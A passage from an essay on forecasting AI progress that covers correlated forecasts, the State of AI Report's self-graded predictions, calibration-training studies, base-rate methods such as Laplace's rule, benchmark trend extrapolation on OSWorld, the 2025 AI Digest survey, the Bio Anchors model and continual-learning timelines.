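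That last figure assumes that the events are independent, which is rarely true in AI. Astra's release affected several of the questions about neuralese at once. A single breakthrough in training could decide questions about benchmarks, agents, company revenue and new laws. A forecaster would then do well or badly on all of them because of one judgment, whether to expect the breakthrough.

A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information about a forecaster's hit rate:

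effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the typical correlation between two outcomes. With 40 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5. If two events each have an 80% chance of happening, a correlation of 0.2 means that when one doesn't happen, the chance that the other doesn't happen either rises from 20% to 36%.

In the example with 40 forecasts, a correlation of 0.2 between them raises the margin of error (one standard deviation) on the hit rate from about 6 percentage points to 19. A shortfall of 20 points, which looked like strong evidence against the forecasts, is then roughly what ordinary bad luck would produce. Asking more questions of the same kind barely reduces the margin, because at that correlation the effective sample size can never exceed five. The same caution applies to the AI questions from the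 2022 tournament on existential risk, since a few years of fast progress would push many of the answers in one direction.

Correlation between questions also rewards recklessness in contests. If 20 questions all depend on one breakthrough with a 50% chance, an honest entrant says 50% throughout and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who says 90% throughout scores 0.01 if the breakthrough comes and 0.81 if it doesn't. The gambler's average is much worse, at 0.41, but if enough people enter, a gambler will win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning. They advise testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one lucky guess can't determine the whole record. A pundit who correctly predicted the last big advance has usually been tested over only one such period.

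### Sixty-nine forecasts without a probability

Few people who write about AI keep any record of their forecasts, but the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

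The forecasters published no probabilities, so these figures don't show whether they were calibrated. The same results would mean excellent calibration on average if they privately gave each prediction about a 48% chance, severe overconfidence and a Brier score of 0.35 if they gave each 80%, and underconfidence if they gave each 20%. We can't measure discrimination either, because we don't know which predictions they considered safe.

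The State of AI Report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions are of unusual events and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. This is fair, since getting half of a set of 10% long shots right would be astonishing. But the argument needs an estimate, made in advance, of how unlikely each event was, and intuition is a poor substitute. When the 2025 predictions came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said most of them seemed like "matters of course". Its example, that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, missed, and only two of the ten predictions were full hits.

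Half credit for partials changes the score a lot in some years. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses, which is 20% if partials count for nothing, 45% at half credit and 70% if they count in full. Across all 69 predictions, the range is 48% to 67%. Partials also cover different situations. One prediction was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. It got half credit because the opposition was real, although the elections hadn't happened when the report went to press. Another was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The report gave half credit for an order that targeted state laws through lawsuits and funding pressure, although it found no such ruling. A prediction with two conditions is less likely to come true in full than a prediction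 with only one of them, but it has more ways to earn half credit.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat the ones marked partly correct with suspicion. It also publishes a reason for every verdict, so outsiders can check the ones marked correct too. This is especially useful for the predictions about architectures, training methods and model scale, which make up about nine of the 69 listed in its *AI predictions for 2027*.

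| Made in | Prediction | Grade | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep learning keeps dominating, with no major alternative | Partial | "Yes", but unclear how to evaluate it |
| 2018 | DeepMind succeeds at StarCraft with reinforcement learning | Hit | AlphaStar beat a leading player 5–0 |
| 2020 | Attention-based networks reach the state of the art in computer vision | Hit | Vision Transformers led the ImageNet benchmark |
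| 2020 | The first model with 10 trillion parameters | Hit | Microsoft demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion |
| 2021 | Transformers replace recurrent networks in learning models of game worlds, and agents using them beat humans in rich games | Hit | Two systems made "progress in this direction" |
| 2021 | A small hybrid vision model matches the best ImageNet accuracy with a tenth of the parameters | Hit | A model with about a fifth of the parameters scored 89.53%, against 90.88% |
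| 2022 | DeepMind trains a 10-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model on several kinds of data | Miss | No public disclosure |
| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as Chinchilla | Hit | GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion |
| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass the state of the art in a complex environment | Miss | Not yet |

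With half credit for partial hits, the score is 72%, well above the report's overall figure. The best of the nine predictions is the one about attention in vision. It predates Google's Vision Transformer paper and was right about both the technique and the field it would move into. But for three of the six hits, the evidence falls short of the prediction's wording. One predicted superhuman play, and the evidence shows only progress towards it. Another relies on a hybrid vision model that missed both of its targets. The third relies on a secondhand figure that puts GPT-4's training data at slightly over nine times Chinchilla's. Grading these three as partial would lower the score to 56%.

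The authors graded another prediction more strictly. In 2019 they predicted a quantum computing breakthrough that would lead to at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. They found the breakthrough and about four start-ups, and graded the prediction "partial". By that standard, the vision model should not have been a full hit. I doubt that the authors meant to flatter themselves, since they reported plenty of embarrassing misses. But it is easy to grade a prediction generously when its general idea proved right, and a grader with no stake in it would probably be less generous.

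The DeepMind miss has a different weakness. The stated reason is that nobody disclosed such a model, which doesn't mean that nobody trained one.

Nine forecasts are too few to show whether the authors forecast architecture better than other subjects. Even 69 independent forecasts leave a 95% margin of error of about 12 points on either side of the 48% hit rate. The margin for each annual score is far wider, since the 2019 edition's 75%, for example, comes from only six forecasts. The nine open predictions for 2027, one of which reads in full "AGI 2027," won't help with calibration either, because they also have no probabilities.

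### Does calibration training help?

Publishing probabilities would let forecasters see their own errors, but the evidence that this improves their forecasts is mixed. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) describes two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants were asked which of two cities had the larger population and how sure they were. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. Another also received a score, based on a more intuitive version of the log score, and regular reports on whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved.

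Longer courses do change people's confidence, though perhaps only by lowering it. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards, so this task alone would have made the course look like a great success. But the analysts also judged true-or-false statements about city populations. They were already underconfident on these, and the course made them more underconfident. Improvement on one task didn't predict improvement on the other.

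*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found a similar effect with a different method. In two rounds, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. Between rounds, they saw predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw more confident ones that matched the AI's real accuracy, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers. Calibration improved only in the group that saw cautious probabilities, where the average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. This group's estimates became less extreme overall, but its members were no better than the other groups at recognising which cells were difficult. In Brier score terms, they reduced their miscalibration without a clear gain in discrimination.

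Language models seem to learn more directly from scores than people do, because training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of scores, while a person has to work out how to respond to a bad one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained with forecasting scores as the reward, then tested on 965 questions that weren't used in training. The models trained on the Brier and log scores both had better Brier scores and lower calibration error than the original model.

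The most encouraging results for human forecasters come from tournaments on world politics. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned participants to less than an hour of training or none, over four years of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 12% better, depending on the year. In the fourth year, training lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.35 on the original 0-to-2 scale, or from about 0.19 to 0.175 on the scale used here. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports average overconfidence of 3% among the forecasters, falling to 1% with training and teamwork. A smaller study of 153 business students forecasting college football, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), also found modest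 gains after less than 30 minutes of training.

The questions in these tournaments are the closest match to AI milestones because they concerned real events with deadlines. The training may have worked where feedback alone failed because it covered much more than confidence. Participants learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, and adjust their forecasts as evidence came in. Taking part in an earlier year made no significant difference by itself, but people who updated their forecasts more often on each question were more accurate.

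In the final year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who ticked "comparison classes", meaning they had started from a group of similar past events, had the best scores. They chose when to tick it, so the method may have been easiest to use on questions that were already easier to forecast. The method is also harder to apply to AI than to elections or missile tests, because someone has to decide which past events a new architecture resembles.

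## Estimates from trends and base rates

The comparison classes that helped the best-trained forecasters can yield a probability without any opinion about the technology. The transformer appeared in 2017, and no other design has replaced it in leading language models in the nine years since. From that record, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, that a successor will take over in the next year.

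### Laplace's rule

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. The success rate so far is 100%, but three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown probability of success and that, before any observations, all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After n trials with s successes, this gives

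chance of success on the next trial = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If an event has not happened in n years, its chance is 1/(n + 2) for the next year and m/(n + m + 1) for the next m years. For a successor to the transformer, the formula gives 23% within three years and 33% within five.

The rule needs a starting year and a definition of a trial, and neither choice is obvious.

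| Counting from | What counts as a trial | Starting assumption | Chance of a successor in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the transformer paper | A year | Laplace | 9% |
| 2017 | A month | Laplace | 10% |
| End of 2022, the release of ChatGPT | A year | Laplace | 17% |
| 2012, with the transformer as one success | A year | Laplace | 13% |
| 2017 | A small unit of research effort | Laplace | 25% |
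| 2017 | A year | Half of dominant designs last eight years | 6% |

If the effort spent on new designs grows by 30% a year, a rate assumed here for illustration, the coming year would account for 25% of all the effort since 2017. A forecaster who counts effort should therefore expect more advances in that year than one who counts years.

The same choices matter even more for bigger questions. A report from Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, applied Laplace's rule to AGI, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 1800 lowered this to 7%, and counting from 2000 raised it to 43%. Treating each year of one researcher's work as a trial gave 71%.

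Laplace's rule also gives initial probabilities that are far too high. It assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial, so a forecaster at Dartmouth who counted each year as a trial would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. Using months as trials would have raised that to 99%, and using two-year periods would have lowered it to 83%. The rule doesn't account for the fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

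### Semi-informative priors

Open Philanthropy's answer is to let the forecaster choose the initial chance. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures it is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

where v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. The report calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some knowledge about similar projects but none about how close this one is to succeeding. The full method has four inputs: the first-trial chance, v, the starting year and the definition of a trial.

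The chance of success in the first trial matters most. To choose it, a forecaster estimates the chance from several groups of comparable events and weights the results by relevance. One of Open Philanthropy's groups was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Its eleven examples took a median of 75 years. After weighing this group against others, Open Philanthropy settled on a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year, with 1 in 300 as the central value. This central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Giving some weight to trials measured by research effort or computing power instead of years, and some to AGI being impossible, raised the central estimate to 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

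The method also keeps trivial changes in the definition of a trial from affecting the estimate. A forecaster who switches from yearly to monthly trials picks a smaller chance of success on the first trial, so that the odds over a decade stay the same.

Image recognition offers one comparison for the transformer. Convolutional networks became the dominant design in that field after one called AlexNet won a major contest in 2012, and Vision Transformers overtook them about eight years later. When v is 1, half of the probability falls within the first N − 1 trials, so a typical lifetime of eight years means N is 9. After nine years without a successor to the transformer, the chance of one appearing is 1/18, or about 6%, in the next year and 15% in the next three years. One precedent is very weak evidence, and assuming a typical lifetime of 20 years instead would lower the chance for the next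 year to about 3%.

The formula always lowers the chance as failures accumulate. That is reasonable if survival shows that a design is hard to beat, but less so if the number of people trying to beat it keeps growing. The method also ignores everything known about the challengers. Open Philanthropy warned that this made its near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of 2020 were nowhere near AGI. Six years later, the same omission makes them look low. The Metaculus median for AGI is now around 2033, while the report's central estimate of the chance of AGI by then is less than 8%. Open Philanthropy intended its number as a starting point for forecasters to adjust, and the 6% to 25% for the transformer should be used the same way.

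### Extending a line through test scores

Base rates suit events that either happen or don't. When a benchmark measures a capability, forecasters can extrapolate from past scores instead. OSWorld, a much-used example, tests whether an agent can do small jobs on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released it, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12%.

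The best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over 2025. Another year of the same gain in percentage points would bring it to 121%, which is impossible. Forecasters avoid this by converting the scores to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the share of tasks completed. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2 and 95% is about 3. Each step of 1 multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 2.7. Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%, and on this scale that S-shaped curve becomes a straight line.

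The OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in one year, an increase of 2.10 in log-odds (from −1.13 to 0.97). Epoch AI, a research organisation, later analysed a survey from the start of 2025 in which the median forecaster expected 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds. That forecast implies an increase of 1.53, about three-quarters of the actual increase.

Adding another 2.10 to 0.97 gives 3.07, or about 96% by the end of 2026. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a November paper from a team at Huawei, reports the latest score, 93.5%, which is slightly below the 94% to 95% that the trend line gives for that time. In late July, the line was at roughly 90%, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists an agent at 90.2%.

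#### Why the line may have been lucky

Two points can't show whether the trend was straight, and these two came from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* reports that the developers revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and have kept changing the instructions since. It adds that repairing tasks that were impossible or needlessly hard makes models appear to improve even if they haven't.

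The type of system changed too. The 72.6% came from software that ran ten attempts at each task and picked the best. The best model on its own scored 66.3% at the end of 2025, which extrapolates to 92% a year later. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reported 88.6% in November, the highest score for a model trained to operate computers, so the 92% forecast looks a few points too high.

A model's score can change when only the software around it changes. Steel.dev, which collects developers' own results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% after Anthropic revised its test setup, up from 79.6%. The increase is 0.40 in log-odds, or more than two months of progress at the 2025 rate.

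Grading mistakes matter most near the top of the scale. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were misgraded. If the same share of the Huawei agent's failures were misgraded, its true score would be about 94.5%. Near that score, one percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.18, compared with 0.04 in the middle of the scale.

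A forecaster who believes that some tasks are impossible can replace the 1 in the formula with a lower ceiling. In 2025, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. A 90% ceiling would have lowered the forecast for the end of 2026 from 96% to 88%, and a 95% ceiling would have lowered it to 92%. Agents had already passed 88% by July. A ceiling that seems well supported can therefore make a forecast worse, particularly when the developers are still repairing the test.

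A score near 100% on the original OSWorld also doesn't mean that agents can do most computer work. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has longer jobs whose steps depend on each other. In the NorthCUA report, Qwen-UI-Agent-27B completes 79.5% of the original tasks but only 13.9% of the new ones. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0, counting only fully completed jobs, although Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading. Forecasters could extend the trend on the original test to estimate when agents would reach a given score, but in June they had almost no past results for forecasting scores on the new one.

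### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran the survey behind the 60% forecast for OSWorld and recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents expected unusually fast progress and were unusually worried about it, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

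The survey opened shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised several of the best scores. The starting figures in the table include o3's scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Rise in log-odds: forecast, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Not a percentage |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06, 0.51 |
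| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11, 2.14 |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53, 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75, 0.78 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code the agent starts with, and 1 is that of a human expert. The close match on this benchmark depends on a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, which was tested on five of the seven tasks. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, apparently the highest possible score.

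The FrontierMath forecast appears to be the most accurate partly because two opposite errors offset each other. People who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual score, because the best model at the time had scored only 2%. Those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. In log-odds, o3's jump from 2% to 24% was more than three times as large as all the progress over the following year, so anyone who expected progress to continue at that pace expected far too much. Part of the jump may also have come from the testing conditions, since the 24% was OpenAI's own figure and Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

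#### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

On Cybench, forecasters predicted about half the progress that occurred, measured in log-odds. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and suggests two causes. Many respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these could attract scrutiny, but companies were more willing to publish them than expected. This second argument was about disclosure, the last of the four events that "feasible" can refer to.

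Respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that coding suited reasoning models, that companies were working hard on this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly correct and can't fully explain why the score stopped at 80.9%. Faulty tasks probably weren't the main reason, since they make up an estimated 5% to 10% of the test. 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so the rest of the gap may be due to inconsistent models or chance.

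This miss looked much smaller by mid-2026. R&D World (2026) reports a score of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, and Claude Mythos 5 had 95.5% by June. The forecast of 88% was less than six months early. When scores are rising quickly, a small error about the pace can turn a confident forecast about a date into a bad one. A question on whether a model would reach 88% would have resolved no with a deadline of the end of 2025, and yes with a deadline of June 2026.

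#### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Only four questions asked for a probability. Under its safety framework, OpenAI rated the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimates for a rise from low to medium were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. The median was 40% for persuasion reaching high, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so that forecast could not be checked.

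The three resolved forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the error about weapons is still useful to examine. Under OpenAI's definition, a model was high risk if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models wouldn't invent new threats, but they underestimated how much models could help novices.

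The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting value, which would have produced about $22 billion from the later base. The outdated figure can therefore account for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms, and faster growth than forecast (about 4.8 times in a year) for the rest.

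Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did.

Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the true value. The ranges did contain it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 86% for OSWorld, but 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The 111 revenue ranges all concern the same outcome, so they amount to a single test.

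Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, helped produce the survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the world is "naively" on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and was about right on the benchmarks. But respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well (slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance), so the benchmark results don't favour 2030 over a later date.

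The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, as well as how much AI speeds up people's work. Its questions run through the end of the year, so the final results are not yet known.

### One wrong number in a trend model

Forecasts of AGI depend on more than one trend, and an error in one can outweigh careful work on the others. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain. It then projected when that much computation would be available, which gave a median date in the 2050s.

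Available computation grows as companies spend more on chips and chips become cheaper. Researchers also find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in "effective" computation. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Effective computation grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6.

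A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI requires a trillion times more effective computation than was available in 2020, and growth stays constant:

- at 3.6 times a year, it takes 21.6 years;
- at 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years;
- with only the algorithmic growth corrected, it takes 13.1 years.

The annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency accounts for more than eight years of the ten-year difference. Over a decade, algorithms become about 14 times as efficient at 30% growth a year and about 59,000 times as efficient at 200%.

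Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, and Cotra said this part of the model had received the least attention. The study measured how much computation each of six models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet. The requirement halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly than on a system nobody has built. In the simplified calculation, keeping the 68% would have brought the date forward by less than four years. Most of the error came from the choice of test. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, unlike frontier AI, and later research found that algorithms improve far more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

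Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic progress as fixed numbers rather than ranges. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A forecaster who had let algorithmic progress vary from 30% to 200% would have seen at once that the answer depended on it.

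When another researcher put Epoch AI's estimates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but agreement with current opinion does not test the model. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much computation AGI requires was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. This error is harder to measure because nobody yet knows the right amount. But at growth of 10.7 times a year, misjudging the requirement by a factor of a thousand would move the date by only three years. The objection is much more serious if more computation alone will never be enough to produce AGI.

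### Methods that have no curve yet

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised that possibility against Cotra's report. He expected a new method to make its calculations irrelevant, much as no amount of spending on 1900 technology would have produced an aeroplane. Writing in 2026, Alexander replied that nothing so drastic had happened and that AI progress had visibly changed pace only twice. Around 2010, training runs began to grow faster, and around 2024, reasoning models began to extend the length of task that agents could complete.

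Extrapolating from trends would still have missed the 2024 change. OpenAI had convincing results from its reasoning project in mid-2023, but outsiders had no scores to extrapolate until o1 came out more than a year later. FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and a trend line drawn the week before would not have predicted the jump.

This is less of a problem for forecasts of capabilities than for forecasts of architecture. A long-running trend in test scores already includes the effects of many past inventions, so forecasters can use it to predict that scores will keep rising without identifying the next invention. They can't use such a trend to forecast a specific invention. Until September 2026, the known share of leading American models with looped layers was zero, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

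Forecasters can get a percentage from a base rate. The first paper on looping a transformer came out in 2018, and by the start of 2026 seven full years had passed without a looped model from a leading American laboratory. Laplace's rule therefore gave an 11% chance that one would appear in the coming year. If the reports about Astra are right, one did, which is only weak evidence that 11% was too low. But the rule would have given the same 11% to every other idea from 2018 that those laboratories had yet to adopt. To rate looping above the others, a forecaster had to look at what it does, how much computation it saves, and why a company might want it.

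## Estimates from technical arguments: when will models learn on the job?

To judge a technique on its merits, forecasters usually start by listing the steps that have to succeed. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply these probabilities together. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, is a good test of this method. Forecasters have given it dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s, and several have explained which step they think is hard.

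Companies freeze a language model's weights before release, so a user can correct the same mistake every week without changing them. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its work, but a network stores all its skills in the same weights, and adjusting them for a new task can erase old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and that large models still have the problem.

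### Multiplying the steps

A made-up estimate for one method of continual learning, with one deadline, might look like this:

- a leading company builds the method into a full-size model: 90%;
- if so, the model can tell which of its attempts at ordinary work went well: 60%;
- if it can, it improves from them quickly without losing old skills: 60%;
- if it does, the company releases it widely: 70%.

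The chance that all four steps happen is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 23%. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate gives 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 39%. Few people can say whether their confidence in such a step is 60% or 70%, so the same forecaster could honestly publish either result.

There may also be several ways to reach the milestone. A company could leave the weights unchanged and give the model better notes and a longer memory for text. It could retrain the model every night on the day's work, or adopt a new design in which part of the network keeps changing during use. If each of these three routes independently had a 23% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.77³, or about 54%.

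The three routes aren't independent. A model that can't tell good work from bad will write misleading notes as readily as it makes harmful changes to its weights. A company that is nervous about releasing one kind of self-changing model will probably be nervous about the others. Suppose all three routes share these two steps, which have 60% and 70% chances of success, and each route has its own 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) of passing the other two. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 0.6 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.46³), or about 38%. Adding more routes that share these steps couldn't raise it above 42%, the chance of passing both.

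### Why long chains come out too low

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and so a 2% chance overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky used this case in *The multiple stage fallacy* to argue that splitting an event into stages makes almost anything look improbable.

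Yudkowsky blames three errors. The most important is failing to learn enough from the earlier successes. Suppose a forecaster thinks continual learning is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. The chance that all four succeed is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴, which is 36%. A forecaster who instead gives every step the average chance of 70% and multiplies gets 0.7⁴, or 24%. This is too low because three successes would be good reason to think the problem is easy, and would raise the chance of the fourth to 84%.

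The second error is to overlook other routes to the outcome. The third is that people avoid giving any step an extreme probability, so a longer list of steps lowers the estimate whatever the subject, and a sceptic can always think of more steps. If each step is given 70%, four steps have a combined probability of 24% and eight have 6%.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional and that one route was far likelier than the rest, and he asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His request is reasonable, because one surprising nomination can't show that a method is biased. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the same idea, allows that a low estimate of Trump's chance of nomination may have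 been sensible in advance. It says the likelier mistake was assigning 50% to each of the last two stages.

Even so, it is very difficult to condition each of about 30 steps properly on the earlier ones, as Kaufman's list required. One commenter noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance to the early steps, in which a person is successfully frozen and kept frozen. If those steps succeeded, cryonics would probably have become a large, well-funded business, which would make it more likely that someone would develop a way to revive people.

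The multiplication is valid and the errors are in the inputs, though Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. A short list of steps that includes alternatives seems safer than a long one that doesn't, and it also lets other people see which step they disagree with.

### Why vivid stories come out too high

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found the opposite bias. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

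Students made the same mistake when estimating the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. Their estimate was 3.1% when the description included a California earthquake as the cause, and 2.2% when it didn't. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, then fail to allow enough for the cause not occurring, which amounts to leaving the probability of the cause out of the multiplication in the previous example.

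People tend to overestimate the probability of a causal story when they judge it as a whole, and to underestimate it when they break it into many steps and give each a moderate probability. The experimental evidence for overestimation is stronger, though it comes from events that everyone considered very unlikely.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus argues that *AI 2027* is persuasive because of its narrative technique, not its forecasting. He then supposes that the darker ending needs eight unlikely things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and treats them as independent "for simplicity", which makes the overall chance about 4 in 100 billion. If the first step kept its 5% chance but each success raised the chance of the next to 50%, the result would be 0.04%, or ten million times larger.

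Marcus also doubted an early step in the scenario, that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. That deadline was probably too early, but not by much. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anyone still using a chain of probabilities like Marcus's should raise the probabilities of the later steps as well as that one.

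### The dated forecasts

| Forecaster | Made in | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A leading model trains almost continuously and never really finishes | January 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job on the job as well as a person does | 50% by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
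| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | October 2025 | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including this one | About a decade |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | February 2026 | Skill files and context clearly prove good enough | Within the year |

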